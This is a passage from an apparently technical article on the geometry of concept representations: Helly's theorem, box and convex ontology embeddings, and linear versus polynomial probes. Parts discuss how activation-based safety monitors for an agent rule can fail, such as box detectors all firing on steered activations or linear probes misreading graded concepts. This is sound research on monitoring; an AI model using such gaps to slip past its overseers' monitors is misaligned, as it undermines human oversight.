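Steering can undo this too, by making a coordinate negative. At (2, 2, −1), the first two of the three probes above both fire.

### Helly's theorem

Half-spaces easily overlap because they are unbounded. Bounded convex regions can be disjoint even on a line, so pairwise exclusion is simple to represent. Joint exclusion is harder because the whole group of regions must have no common point while every smaller group still overlaps.

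Eduard Helly's theorem, published in 1923, gives the number of dimensions this takes. Bárány and Kalai (2021) state it in *Helly-type Problems* for a finite list of at least d + 1 convex regions in d dimensions. If every d + 1 of the regions share a point, then all the regions share a point.

On a line, convex regions are intervals, and by the theorem, if every two intervals on a list overlap, then all of them share a point. This is because the interval that starts last and the one that ends first share a point, which comes after every start and before every end, so it lies in all the intervals. (If intervals tie for last start or first end, the argument uses one that excludes the tied endpoint, if there is one.) For example, if every two of three talks overlap in time, then all three are under way at some moment.

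Johann Radon found a proof of Helly's theorem for higher dimensions in 1921, before Helly published his own. It uses the fact that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. For example, four points in general position in a plane either form a convex quadrilateral, whose diagonals cross, or leave one point inside the triangle formed by the others.

If every three of four convex regions in a plane share a point, then all four share one. Let p₁ be a point shared by regions 2, 3 and 4, let p₂ be one shared by regions 1, 3 and 4, and so on. Suppose the segment from p₁ to p₂ crosses the segment from p₃ to p₄. Regions 3 and 4 contain both p₁ and p₂, so they contain the first segment. Regions 1 and 2 contain both p₃ and p₄, so they contain the second. The crossing is on both segments, so it lies in all four regions. If instead p₄ lies inside the triangle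 with corners p₁, p₂ and p₃, then region 4 contains those corners and so contains p₄, which the other three regions contain already. For more than four regions, one replaces two of them with their overlap and repeats the argument.

Helly's theorem limits the size of minimal forbidden sets. Suppose k concepts form such a set in d dimensions, so that every k − 1 of their regions share a point but no single point lies in all k. If k − 1 were at least d + 1, every d + 1 regions would share a point, and by the theorem all k would too. So k − 1 ≤ d, which means **a minimal forbidden set of k concepts needs at least k − 1 dimensions**. Meta's rule needs two dimensions, and a rule that allows any nine of ten properties, but not all ten, needs nine.

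Half-spaces achieve this minimum. Suppose k probes in k − 1 dimensions have directions that point from the centre of a simplex to its corners, and each probe has a positive threshold. The directions add up to zero, so the probes cannot all fire at once, but any k − 1 of the directions are linearly independent, so any k − 1 probes can fire together. *Helly's Theorem* (Grinberg, 2026) shows the same pattern in the four faces of a tetrahedron, using the planes x = 0, y = 0, z = 0 and x + y + z = 1. Any three of these planes meet at a point, but no point lies on all four. It adds that a Venn diagram of four discs cannot show this pattern, because the discs lie in a plane.

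The same limit applies to non-convex regions if every overlap is either empty or a single piece without holes, as Helly himself proved. The limit can be higher when regions are made of separate convex pieces. Tancer (2011), in *Intersection patterns of convex sets via simplicial complexes, a survey*, describes a theorem by Amenta about such regions. If every region and every overlap has at most m pieces, a minimal forbidden set can have up to m(d + 1) members, so allowing two pieces per region would double the limit.

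### How many dimensions are enough

Helly's theorem gives a minimum number of dimensions. *Every Binary Code Can Be Realized by Convex Sets*, by Franke and Muthiah, gives a number that is always enough. If a rule allows N combinations of concepts, not counting the empty one, convex regions can produce exactly those combinations in N − 1 dimensions.

Their construction gives each combination its own piece of a simplex. Take the rule that exactly two of A, B and C hold, which allows AB, AC and BC. Draw a triangle with corners O, P and Q, and divide it as follows:

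- AB gets the point O.
- AC gets the edge from O to P, without O.
- BC gets the rest of the triangle.

The region for A is then the whole edge from O to P, the region for B is the triangle without any point of that edge except O, and the region for C is the triangle without O. All three are convex. The pieces do not overlap, so no other combination occurs inside the triangle. With more combinations, each new piece adds a corner and a dimension. The regions stay convex because a segment from an earlier piece to a later one lies entirely in the later piece, except for its starting point.

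For some rules, N − 1 dimensions is also the minimum. If exactly n − 1 of n concepts must hold, there are n allowed combinations, and by Helly's theorem they need at least n − 1 dimensions. So no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every rule.

For most rules, the construction uses more dimensions than necessary. Some rules only forbid groups of concepts from holding together, so any part of an allowed combination is also allowed. Pairwise and joint exclusion are both of this type. For such rules, Wegner proved in 1967, and Perel'man independently later, that 2D + 1 dimensions are enough when the largest compatible group has D + 1 concepts, no matter how many concepts there are in total. The proof sketched in Tancer's survey starts with convex regions arranged so that every D + 1 of them touch, then trims the regions slightly wherever a forbidden group meets.

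Many concepts can fit into few dimensions because convex regions can be thin. A thousand straight lines can be drawn in a plane so that every two cross but no three meet at a point. Thickening each line slightly turns it into a convex region, and any two of the concepts can then occur together but no three can. In five dimensions, a thousand thin slabs can allow any five concepts together but no six.

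Other rules need more dimensions than their minimal forbidden sets suggest. For example, a rule might allow any choice of one concept from each of three pairs of opposites, such as true and false, harmful and harmless, and formal and informal. Every minimal forbidden set has two members, so Helly's theorem alone would allow a line. Tancer notes that this pattern does not fit even in a plane. If it did, the plane would contain a point for each of the eight ways of choosing one concept from every pair. A straight line can separate the points for one concept from those for its opposite, so three lines would put all eight points in different pieces of the plane. But three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces. The same count in higher dimensions shows that m independent pairs of opposites need m dimensions.

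Another example shows that Wegner's bound cannot be lowered in general. Suppose five "hub" concepts exclude one another, and each of the ten pairs of hubs has a "link" concept that can occur with either hub but with nothing else. Again, every minimal forbidden set is a pair. If this pattern fitted in a plane, one could draw five points and join every two of them with curves that never cross, which is impossible. The pattern therefore needs three dimensions, which is Wegner's bound when the largest compatible groups have two concepts. Wegner proved this case and suspected that his bound was also the best possible for larger groups. Tancer (2011) proved this in *d-representability of simplicial complexes of fixed dimension*.

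| Rule | Minimum from Helly | Fewest that work | 2D + 1 | N − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten concepts, one at a time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Three concepts, any two together | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ten concepts, any nine together | 9 | 9 | 17 | 1,021 |
| Three independent pairs of opposites | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| Five hubs and ten links | 1 | 3 | 3 | 34 |
| 1,000 concepts, any five together | 5 | 5 | 9 | over 8 trillion |

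People often know more about two concepts than whether they can overlap. Red and orange share a border, for example, and every Italian restaurant is a restaurant. Schockaert and Li's *Convex Solutions of RCC8 Networks* studies such descriptions with Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces in mind. RCC8 is a language with eight relations between two regions, including being apart, touching, partly overlapping and lying inside. The paper proves that any consistent description of up to 2n + 1 regions has a solution with convex regions in n dimensions, when n is at least 2. This covers seven concepts in the three dimensions of colour and 8,193 in 4,096 dimensions. RCC8 only relates regions in pairs, so it cannot express joint exclusion.

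In a plane, convex regions can fail to satisfy constraints among only six regions. Suppose a and b touch along a border, x and y lie inside a, and u and v lie inside b. Both x and y touch both u and v, but x is apart from y, and u is apart from v. If the regions are convex, a and b can touch only along a straight line, so all the contacts lie on that line. Since u touches both x and y, it must contain the gap between them on the line. The same is true of v, so u and v overlap, which violates the requirement that they be apart.

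### What extra dimensions cannot repair

Some of the regions in Franke and Muthiah's construction are fragile. In the triangle, A and B hold together only at the point O, so any move away from O, however small, makes at least one of them false. Requiring each region to be *open* avoids this. A region is open if every point in it can move slightly in any direction without leaving the region, as in a half-space w·x > b. Under this requirement, some rules cannot be represented, no matter how many dimensions the space has.

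Curto and colleagues give the basic case, in which every A is B or C but never both. If some A's are B and others are C, a straight line connects one of the first kind to one of the second. If A is convex, the whole line stays inside A, so every point on it must be in B or C. The point where the line first leaves B cannot itself be in B, because B is open and would extend a little further, so it must be in C. But C is also open, so it contains points just before that one, which are still in B, and the two regions overlap in violation of the rule.

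The argument assumes that A is convex but doesn't assume this of B or C, so curved boundaries for B and C would not help. For example, if the activations for "request" form a convex region, no two open regions can divide it into harmful and harmless without leaving some requests out. One way around this is to include the boundary in one of the regions, as in the rule "harmful if w·x ≥ b", but then the smallest disturbance can flip the label of a request on the boundary. Another is to separate the regions with a strip of undecided requests, which keeps pairwise exclusion but gives up the exactly-one constraint. If the network produces no activations near the boundary, the exactly-one constraint can still hold on the data.

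Curto and colleagues extend the argument from gaps to holes. Suppose every agent session has at least one of Meta's three properties, and any two can occur together but not all three. The regions for the properties would have to surround a hole in the region for "session", but a convex region has no holes. For example, if the probes 120° apart have thresholds of 0.2, none of them fires in a small triangle around the origin, and if the thresholds are −0.2, all three fire in a triangle there. At exactly zero, the rule fails only at the origin, where no probe fires.

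Convexity does not limit rules that only forbid groups of concepts from holding together. Curto and colleagues report that open convex regions can produce any list of combinations that contains every overlap of its largest combinations. For example, if AB and AC are both largest combinations, the list must also contain A alone. Rules that only forbid groups always meet this condition, because they allow every part of an allowed combination. Convexity can be an obstacle only when a rule also requires something to hold.

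Half-spaces can satisfy fewer of these rules than open convex regions in general. In a four-concept example from Itskov and colleagues, adapted here to refusals, chemistry and malware exclude each other, and every harmful request that the model does not refuse concerns one or the other. Open convex regions can satisfy this in a plane if the refusal region cuts through the middle of the harmful region and leaves two separate ends, one for chemistry and one for malware. With half-spaces, the harmful requests that the model does not refuse form a single convex region, which cannot split into two ends, so the first obstacle applies here too.

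If a concept and its negation are both convex, the concept must be a half-space, apart from points on the boundary. The two regions are disjoint, so a flat boundary can separate them, and together they fill the space, so each takes up one whole side. Assuming that "harmful" and "not harmful" are both convex across the whole space therefore means assuming that a linear probe can separate them. Likewise, if several convex regions fill the space and every point belongs to exactly one of them, all the borders between them must be flat, as they are between argmax cells.

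Lienkaemper (2022), in *Combinatorial Geometry of Neural Codes, Neural Data Analysis, and Neural Networks*, shows that deciding whether open convex regions can produce a given list of combinations is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every list. Tancer's survey reports that even for pure exclusion rules, it is NP-hard to decide whether a rule fits in a given number of dimensions, when that number is two or more.

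### How tightly the limits bind

In a large network, Helly's theorem hardly restricts the rules that people write. Convex regions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B could have minimal forbidden sets of 4,097 concepts, and Meta's rule has three. The dimension limit matters more for independent pairs of opposites, since each pair uses up a dimension. (For boxes with sides parallel to the axes, extra dimensions do not raise the limit on minimal forbidden sets at all.)

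The limits are strict when a readout uses only a few dimensions. Suppose a researcher projects activations onto r directions and draws convex regions in the smaller space. The projection alone determines which regions an activation falls in, so Helly's theorem applies with r in place of d, and the readout can encode minimal forbidden sets of at most r + 1 concepts. On a single "risk" axis, for instance, no choice of intervals can encode Meta's rule, because if every two of the three properties can occur together, all three can. This holds even if the network represents the rule in its other dimensions.

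If the half-spaces defined by k separate linear probes form a minimal forbidden set, their directions must span exactly k − 1 dimensions. Helly's theorem requires at least k − 1, and if the directions spanned k, they would be linearly independent and the half-spaces would exclude nothing. Training probes separately does nothing to produce this alignment, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it will almost never occur. Adding dimensions therefore makes larger joint exclusions possible but makes separately trained probes less likely to encode any.

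In a low-dimensional readout, if many small groups of convex concept regions overlap, some point must lie in many regions at once. By a sharpened form of Helly's theorem that Bárány and Kalai describe, if a fraction α of all groups of d + 1 convex regions have a common point, then some point lies in at least a fraction 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(d + 1)) of all the regions. For example, if a two-dimensional readout has regions for 100 concepts and half of all triples can occur together, some point lies in the regions of at least 21 concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees less than one concept in five thousand for the same α, which is no restriction.

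Even with unlimited dimensions, a joint exclusion over many concepts leaves little room for error. *Theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, and Tverberg without dimension* (Adiprasito, Bárány and colleagues, 2018) shows that if every k of a set of convex regions inside a ball of radius 1 share a point, then some point lies within 1/√k of every region, whatever the dimension. For a rule that allows any nine of ten concepts but not all ten, this bound is a third of the radius. For one that allows any 100 of 101, it is a tenth. The faces of a regular simplex leave even less room than the bound permits. With ten faces, the centre is only a ninth of the radius from each. If the boundary of every region were off by that much, all ten concepts could hold at once. Pairwise exclusion avoids this problem because classes at the corners of a simplex keep a wide margin however many there are.

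## Exclusions that box-shaped regions cannot represent in any dimension

Helly's theorem allows larger minimal forbidden sets as the number of dimensions grows, but for some convex shapes the size limit stays the same. The simplest is the axis-aligned *box*, which limits each coordinate to an interval, such as 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5. Boxes in any number of dimensions cannot encode Meta's rule, which allows an agent any two of three risky properties but never all three. Researchers have studied the consequences of this limit in *knowledge-base embeddings*, which represent facts and rules geometrically.

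### Facts and rules as geometry

In this field, an *ontology* is a list of facts about individuals ("Moby is a whale") together with general rules ("every whale is a mammal"). SNOMED, for example, is an ontology for clinical records. Lists of facts usually have gaps, and an embedding can suggest the missing facts.

The embedding gives each individual a point and each concept a region. An individual belongs to a concept if its point lies in the concept's region. "Every whale is a mammal" means that the whale region lies inside the mammal region, and "A and B exclude each other" means that their regions share no points, not even points where no individual lies. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding*, require this because someone might later add a new individual at any point.

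Training starts from random regions and adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how badly they violate the stated facts and rules. A loss of zero means that all the facts and rules hold.

*Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães et al., 2024) compares methods that use balls, boxes, cones and general convex regions. Boxes are popular because they need only two numbers per dimension to store, and because the overlap of two boxes is always another box, whereas two partly overlapping balls share a lens-shaped region.

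### Overlap in pairs forces joint overlap

Two boxes share a point exactly when their intervals overlap in every coordinate. Suppose every two boxes on a list overlap. Then in each coordinate, every two of their intervals overlap, so all the intervals share a number, just as three talks that overlap in pairs are all under way at some moment. Taking one shared number from each coordinate gives a point that lies in all the boxes. This holds in any number of dimensions, so a minimal forbidden set of boxes cannot have more than two members.

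*Understanding the Expressive Capabilities of Knowledge Base Embeddings under Box Semantics* (Leemhuis and Kutz, 2025) gives a basic example of a consistent ontology that no boxes can satisfy. It has three individuals and three concepts, A, B and C. The first individual belongs to A and B, the second to B and C, and the third to A and C, while a rule prohibits anything from belonging to all three concepts.

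Taking the middle value of the three individuals in each coordinate gives a point where the rule fails. If they are at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 5), that point is (1, 1). Box A contains (0, 0) and (1, 5), so it contains every point between them in both coordinates, including (1, 1). The same reasoning puts (1, 1) in boxes B and C.

Rules that allow any two of three properties together, but not all three, are common outside mathematics. Dolphins are aquatic mammals, bats are flying mammals and flying fish are aquatic animals that more or less fly, but no aquatic mammal flies. In project management, a product can be any two of cheap, quick to make and rich in features, but not all three. Leemhuis and Kutz's most serious example is three drugs that are safe in pairs but have severe side effects when a patient takes all three.

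A box embedding of such an ontology has to break the rule or misplace an individual, so when training ends with a loss above zero, more training or more dimensions will not remove the error. Bourgaux and colleagues had already shown, method by method, that existing box embeddings fail on some consistent ontologies. Leemhuis and Kutz found a reason that applies to any method in which "A and B" means the overlap of two boxes and an impossible concept means an empty region.

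Boxes can represent any set of pairwise exclusions if each concept has its own coordinate. In that coordinate, the concept spans the interval from 0 to 1, the concepts it excludes span 2 to 3, and all other concepts span 0 to 3. Two concepts that exclude each other are then disjoint in both of their own coordinates, while any two compatible concepts overlap in every coordinate.

Pairwise exclusion may even be too easy to represent with boxes. Two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap in every coordinate, so a gap in one coordinate is enough to make them disjoint. If their intervals had an independent 99% chance of overlapping in each of 500 coordinates, the boxes would have less than a 1% chance of overlapping. Leemhuis and Kutz leave open whether training favours exclusions for this reason.

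### Rules that do not fit and rules nobody stated

The extended journal version, *Trustworthy Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Leemhuis and Kutz, 2025), distinguishes two ways in which boxes can misrepresent an ontology. Boxes may be unable to represent the ontology at all, or they may represent it only by also satisfying a rule that it does not contain.

An ontology is *Helly-satisfiable* if its facts and rules can all be true in some situation where any three concepts that overlap in pairs also have a common member. These concepts include ones that the ontology's language can build from simpler concepts, such as "aquatic mammal" or "animal that eats fish". Checking groups of three is therefore enough, because combining some of the concepts in a larger group reduces it to three.

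Leemhuis and Kutz detect problem ontologies by assuming the Helly property holds and looking for a contradiction. Whenever the listed individuals show that each pair of three concepts overlaps, the procedure adds an imaginary individual that belongs to all three. In the animal example, it adds a flying aquatic mammal because of the dolphin, the bat and the flying fish. The rule forbids such an animal, so the ontology is not Helly-satisfiable.

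The procedure misses the problem if the ontology implies that an individual exists without naming it. Suppose the ontology lists a dolphin, a bat and a member of a photography club, and contains the rule that every member of the club has photographed an aquatic animal that flies. Such an animal must exist, but the ontology doesn't name one. The full test therefore first adds a named individual for every concept that cannot be empty, then applies the procedure, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. An ontology is Helly-satisfiable if and only if the result is consistent. The test always finishes, but Leemhuis and Kutz have not worked out how long it takes or built a program to run it. They also do not know whether every Helly-satisfiable ontology has a box embedding.

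The second problem appears if we remove the flying fish from the animal example but keep the dolphin, the bat and the rule against flying aquatic mammals. Boxes can now satisfy every constraint, but only if "aquatic" and "flying" do not overlap. This rules out flying fish, which the ontology allows. A system that used this embedding to predict new facts would reject a flying fish because of the shape of its regions, regardless of the data.

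Researchers call an embedding *strongly faithful* if it satisfies only what the ontology implies. A working system with such an embedding could predict nothing new, but strong faithfulness is a good test of whether a shape imposes extra rules. Leemhuis and Kutz call an ontology *Helly-faithful* if it stays Helly-satisfiable when any facts consistent with it are added. An ontology with the rule against flying aquatic mammals is not Helly-faithful, even if it contains no individuals, because someone could add the dolphin, the bat and the flying fish. Boxes can represent the rule only if at least one of the three pairs of concepts is made mutually exclusive. An ontology must be Helly-faithful to have a strongly faithful box embedding, but being Helly-faithful does not guarantee that one exists.

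Leemhuis and Kutz note that large ontologies such as SNOMED contain no exclusion rules and so formally avoid the conflict. They think this is often because the developers cared more about hierarchies than about exclusions, so the concepts may still exclude one another in reality.

Other shapes avoid this limit but have other drawbacks. Three discs in a plane can overlap in pairs without a common point. But when two balls share more than a single point, their overlap is a ball only if one lies inside the other. So if a third ball has to equal the overlap of B and C, one of B and C must contain the other, even if the ontology implies neither inclusion. Axis-aligned cones restrict each coordinate to be non-negative, non-positive, zero or anything. Leemhuis and Kutz report that these cones can represent any consistent ontology in a richer language with "not" and "or". As Bourgaux and colleagues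 describe, no individual may lie at the origin, so cones that meet only there have no individual in common. For example, let A require z = 0, B require x = 0 and C require y = 0, with the other coordinates non-negative. Each pair of cones shares half an axis, and all three share only the origin. However, these cones are flat, so the slightest disturbance can move a point out of its concept. Leemhuis and Kutz add that axis-aligned cones represent similarity poorly, while more general cones require heavy computation and tend to overfit. They consider the limits of boxes a reasonable tradeoff for regions that are easy to learn.

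### Testing two coordinates at a time

Boxes are so restricted because they test each coordinate separately. Testing coordinates in pairs raises the limit, but only by one.

Charpenay and Schockaert (2024), in *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings*, study relations between two individuals, such as "is a parent of". If each individual has n coordinates, an ordered pair of individuals is a point with 2n coordinates, and a relation is a region of such points. In their model, each coordinate of the first individual and the matching coordinate of the second form a point in a plane, which must lie in an octagon whose sides are horizontal, vertical or at 45 degrees.

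They prove a negative result that covers any convex shape in these planes, including octagons. It concerns four relations, r₁ to r₄, of which any three can hold for the same pair of individuals but all four cannot. The rules use four further relations:

- s₁ implies r₂, r₃ and r₄; s₂ implies r₁, r₃ and r₄; and likewise for s₃ and s₄.
- r₂, r₃ and r₄ together imply s₁.
- s₁ and r₁ exclude each other.

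If no region is empty, the first line implies that every three of r₁ to r₄ overlap. By Helly's theorem, all four then share a point in each plane. Combining these points gives a point of the full space that lies in all four regions. By the second line, this point also lies in s₁, which contradicts the third line. So at least one region must be empty.

An empty region satisfies the rules, but it lies inside every other region. If s₁ is empty, for example, the embedding also satisfies "s₁ implies r₁", which is not one of the rules and is nearly the opposite of the stated exclusion.

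General convex regions avoid this in four dimensions, where each point represents a pair of individuals with two coordinates each. Charpenay and Schockaert place s₁ to s₄ at the corners of a tetrahedron and make each r the face opposite the corner with the same number. They use a tetrahedron because any three of its faces meet but all four do not. A tilted face can relate three coordinates at once, whereas the octagon model compares only two at a time.

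The result also contradicts a claim by BoxE's developers that their earlier model could capture any consistent set of rules of several kinds, including exclusions. But without exclusion rules, octagons can represent any set of rules about symmetry, inverse relations, one relation implying another, and two relations together implying a third, without adding unstated rules of these kinds.

The same argument works when a readout divides the coordinates into blocks of k and applies a convex condition to each block. Helly's theorem applies within each block, so a minimal forbidden set has at most k + 1 members. In 4,096 dimensions, the limit is two for boxes, three for blocks of two, 65 for blocks of 64, and 4,097 for arbitrary convex regions.

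### Ontologies that do fit

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove that general convex regions can represent ontologies made of *quasi-chained* rules, provided that some finite set of individuals can satisfy all the rules and facts. A rule is quasi-chained if each of its conditions shares at most one variable with the conditions before it. "If x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" qualifies because its two conditions share only y. Any exclusion among concepts, pairwise or joint, also qualifies because it involves only one individual.

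The construction represents each individual as a vector with a 1 on its own axis and 0 on all the others. The region for a concept is the convex hull of its members. Every point in the region is a weighted average of those members, so its coordinates are zero for all non-members. A point in the regions for A, B and C could therefore have non-zero coordinates only for individuals that belong to all three concepts. If there are no such individuals, all its coordinates would have to be zero, but they must add up to 1, so no such point exists.

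In Leemhuis and Kutz's example, this construction places the three individuals at the corners of a triangle and represents the three concepts as its edges. Every two edges share a corner, but no point lies on all three. The construction needs roughly one dimension per individual, so it would be impractical for a large ontology.

Convex regions can fail to represent even pairwise exclusion when a rule is not quasi-chained. Another of Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert's examples has two mutually exclusive relations, which we can read as "is on the same side as" and "is on the opposite side from". If two rivals are at 0 and 1, the "same" region must contain (0, 0) and (1, 1), because each rival is on their own side, and the "opposite" region must contain (0, 1) and (1, 0). If both regions are convex, both contain the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). Giving each person more coordinates does not help, because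 the midpoints still coincide. The exclusion can still hold on the data, since the regions could be two crossing segments with nobody at 0.5, but it cannot hold across the whole space. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert suggest passing the pair through a nonlinear function before applying a convex region.

Two other positive results depend on what the ontology's language can express. In *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings*, Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2024) prove that every ontology in the language normalized ELH has a strongly faithful embedding with convex regions. But rules in this language can only express that belonging to some concepts or relations implies belonging to others. They cannot express that two concepts are disjoint, and the paper notes that ontologies in this language can never be inconsistent. The theorem therefore shows that convex regions can represent hierarchies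 without adding rules that the ontology doesn't imply, but it doesn't show whether they can represent exclusion.

*BoxLitE* (Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) proves that every consistent ontology in DL-Lite_H, a language that can state that A excludes B, has a strongly faithful box embedding. This does not conflict with the limit on boxes, because DL-Lite_H cannot put "A and B" in the condition of a rule. It therefore cannot express a joint exclusion directly, or build one from a pairwise exclusion as the octagon example does. An ontology with no named individuals needs at most as many dimensions as its number of concepts plus three times its number of relations, so one with ten concepts and two relations needs at most 16.

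BoxLitE represents "not A" with a second box, because the region outside a box is not convex. The two boxes can be disjoint, but they do not fill the space, so the status of an individual outside both is unknown. BoxLitE can therefore represent that A and "not A" exclude each other, but not that exactly one of them holds for every individual.

### From designed embeddings to neurons

In all these embeddings, the designers chose the shape of the regions. Training a language model imposes no such shape on its concepts, so the results do not show which exclusions a network can represent. The results do apply to a readout that defines concepts by separate interval tests on individual neurons, where each neuron is one coordinate of the activation. For example, "neuron 12 is above 0.5 and neuron 40 is between 1 and 2" defines a box that is unbounded in all other coordinates.

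Suppose a monitor for Meta's rule has a box-shaped detector for each of the three properties, and each pair of detectors fires together on some activation. Taking the median of those three activations at each neuron gives an activation on which all three detectors fire. The network may never produce this activation, in which case the exclusion still holds on the data, but steering could produce it. Restricting activations to non-negative values can make half-spaces exclude one another, but boxes still have this problem because the median of three non-negative numbers is also non-negative.

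This argument holds only when the coordinates can take any combination of values, as the entries of an activation vector can across the whole space. For example, each of the three probes 120° apart fires when its reading exceeds 0.2, so in a space with the three readings as axes, the detectors are boxes that all contain (1, 1, 1). But no activation produces those readings, because they always add up to zero. Interval tests on the features of a sparse autoencoder can likewise encode joint exclusion if no activation produces the combination of feature values where the boxes meet.

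Fitting boxes to a network's activations could also produce a false finding. If a researcher trains three boxes and penalises any point that lies in all of them, the boxes can avoid the penalty only if at least one pair is disjoint. If few examples contain both of that pair's concepts, the researcher may conclude that the network treats the two as incompatible, when the boxes' shape forced the separation.

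The limit disappears if each concept can be a union of boxes, even on a line. Suppose A holds near 1 and 3, B near 1 and 2, and C near 2 and 3. Each pair of concepts then overlaps near one of these numbers, but all three never hold at once. A decision tree that tests one neuron at a time can produce regions like these, but the regions are no longer convex.

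## The view that exclusion needs a nonlinear readout

So far, exclusion has meant that certain concept regions share no points. A safety monitor instead has to detect when an activation falls where two concept regions overlap. The activations that break a rule form one region, and those that obey it form another. These regions may not be half-spaces even when the concept regions are, so a monitor may have to combine its readings nonlinearly.

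### "Not both"

Let concept A be the half-space x₁ > 0 and concept B the half-space x₂ > 0. Activations with both concepts fill the upper right quarter of the plane, a convex region. Activations that satisfy the rule "not both" fill the other three quarters, which form an L shape. The points (2, −1) and (−1, 2) satisfy the rule, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), violates it, so the allowed region is not convex.

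Extra dimensions do not change this if the boundaries of A and B still cross. The overlap of A and B is then a wedge, and a linear probe always fires on a whole half-space, so it cannot fire on only the wedge.

A linear probe can still detect every violation if the network represents each concept as exactly 0 or 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is then 2 when both concepts hold and at most 1 otherwise, so the probe x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 makes no mistakes. The same method works for larger groups. With three concepts, a threshold of 1.5 on the sum detects any breach of pairwise exclusion, and a threshold of 2.5 detects a breach of joint exclusion, such as an agent with all three of Meta's risky properties.

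The method fails when activations are graded. Suppose a concept holds when its coordinate exceeds 0.5. At (0.6, 0.6) both concepts hold and the sum is 1.2. At (1, 0.4) only A holds, but the sum is 1.4. Any threshold on the sum that is low enough to flag the first point also flags the second.

This problem came up in the discussion of Marks (2024), *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a blog post about how language models combine concepts. Marks had written that if linear probes can read two concepts, a linear probe can also read whether both are present. A commenter replied with a counterexample, which Marks accepted, where the two coordinates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best threshold for x₁ + x₂ is then 4/3, which misclassifies one activation in twelve, compared with one in four for a monitor that never reports a violation. Marks expected real concepts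 to form tighter clusters, which would make the linear probe more accurate.

### "Exactly one"

The exactly-one constraint is harder. For two concepts, it is the *XOR* function, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A linear probe for XOR would have to fire at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not at (0, 0) or (1, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). A linear probe that fires at two points also fires at their midpoint, and one that fires at neither point doesn't fire there, so the probe would have to both fire and not fire at (0.5, 0.5). A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four points right.

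Moving the four points elsewhere in the plane can make XOR readable by a linear probe, but it makes some other function and its opposite unreadable. Another commenter on Marks's post observed that linear probes can read at most 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two concepts, however the points are arranged in two dimensions.

Requiring two linear tests to both pass can detect XOR when x₁ and x₂ are close to 0 or 1, since exactly one concept then holds when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. That region is a strip, which is convex but is not a half-space. This method fails for graded concepts. If A holds when x₁ > 0 and B holds when x₂ > 0, exactly one holds in the upper left and lower right quarters of the plane, and neither this region nor the rest of the plane is convex. Multiplying x₁ by x₂ solves the problem, because exactly one concept holds when x₁x₂ < 0, ignoring points on the boundaries.

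### Polynomial probes

A sufficiently flexible nonlinear probe can learn a task by itself, so its success may reveal little about the network. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) look for a principled limit on how flexible a probe should be.

They start with two language models that give every possible next token the same score on every input. Each model computes these scores by applying a linear map to its last activation. Under mild conditions, mainly that the activations span the whole space and that the scoring map discards none of it, an invertible linear map must relate the two models' last activations. If the scores include constant terms, the activations may also differ by a shift. A linear map plus a shift is called an *affine* map, and it can rotate, stretch, skew and move the space.

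Since the two models behave identically, Lee and Kondor argue that a concept readable in one should be readable in the other by the same kind of probe. Half-spaces meet this requirement because an affine map turns a half-space into another half-space, but axis-aligned boxes don't because a rotation tilts them.

Many families of functions meet this requirement, including the family of all continuous functions, so Lee and Kondor also require the probe scores to form a linear space of finite dimension. Adding two scores or multiplying one by a number must give another score in the family, and a fixed, finite list of coefficients must describe every score. They prove that the only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, apart from the trivial family whose only score is zero. Stability under shifts leaves polynomials, exponentials, waves and their products,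 and stability under stretching then leaves only the polynomials. If the family contained eˣ, for example, it would also have to contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, which no finite list of coefficients could cover.

A linear probe is a polynomial of degree one. A quadratic probe adds products such as x₁x₂, which XOR needs. Lee and Kondor confirmed this on artificial data by embedding two independent yes-or-no values in 64 dimensions. A linear probe for whether the values matched was right 50.1% of the time, and a quadratic probe was always right.

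Polynomials are less suited to "both", because no polynomial of any degree can be positive exactly where x₁ and x₂ are both positive. Such a polynomial would have to change sign across the right half of the horizontal axis. But a polynomial that changes sign all along half a line also changes sign across almost all of the other half, so it would also be positive somewhere on the left of the plane, where x₁ is negative.

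Two linear probes joined by "and" detect it exactly. Affine maps also preserve such pairs, but Lee and Kondor's theorem excludes them because their scores do not form a linear space. A pair's score is the lower of its two readings, and the sum of two such scores is usually not the lower of any two readings. The theorem therefore singles out polynomials only if one requires the scores to form a linear space. It holds exactly only for the last layer, and Lee and Kondor note that earlier layers may have other symmetries.

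A full quadratic probe is also large, with about 8.4 million coefficients in 4,096 dimensions. Lee and Kondor therefore prefer a probe that multiplies two linear readings and adds a linear probe. This form has about 12,300 coefficients and is preserved under affine maps. They tested it on grammatical agreement. A subject and verb agree if both are singular or both plural, so disagreement is an XOR.

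Lee and Kondor ran the test on Pythia, a family of small language models. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied each probe to both a subject and a verb, and gave the 60 scores to a second classifier, which they call a *head*. They measured each head by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

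| Model | Linear head | Full quadratic head | Product head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic head did worse than the product head because it overfitted; its AUROC on the training data was at least 0.995. Probes on the raw activations, including ones that multiplied the two words' activations, scored 20 to 32 percentage points below the product head. Reading the simple concepts linearly before combining them therefore helped.

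### Errors of refusal and compliance

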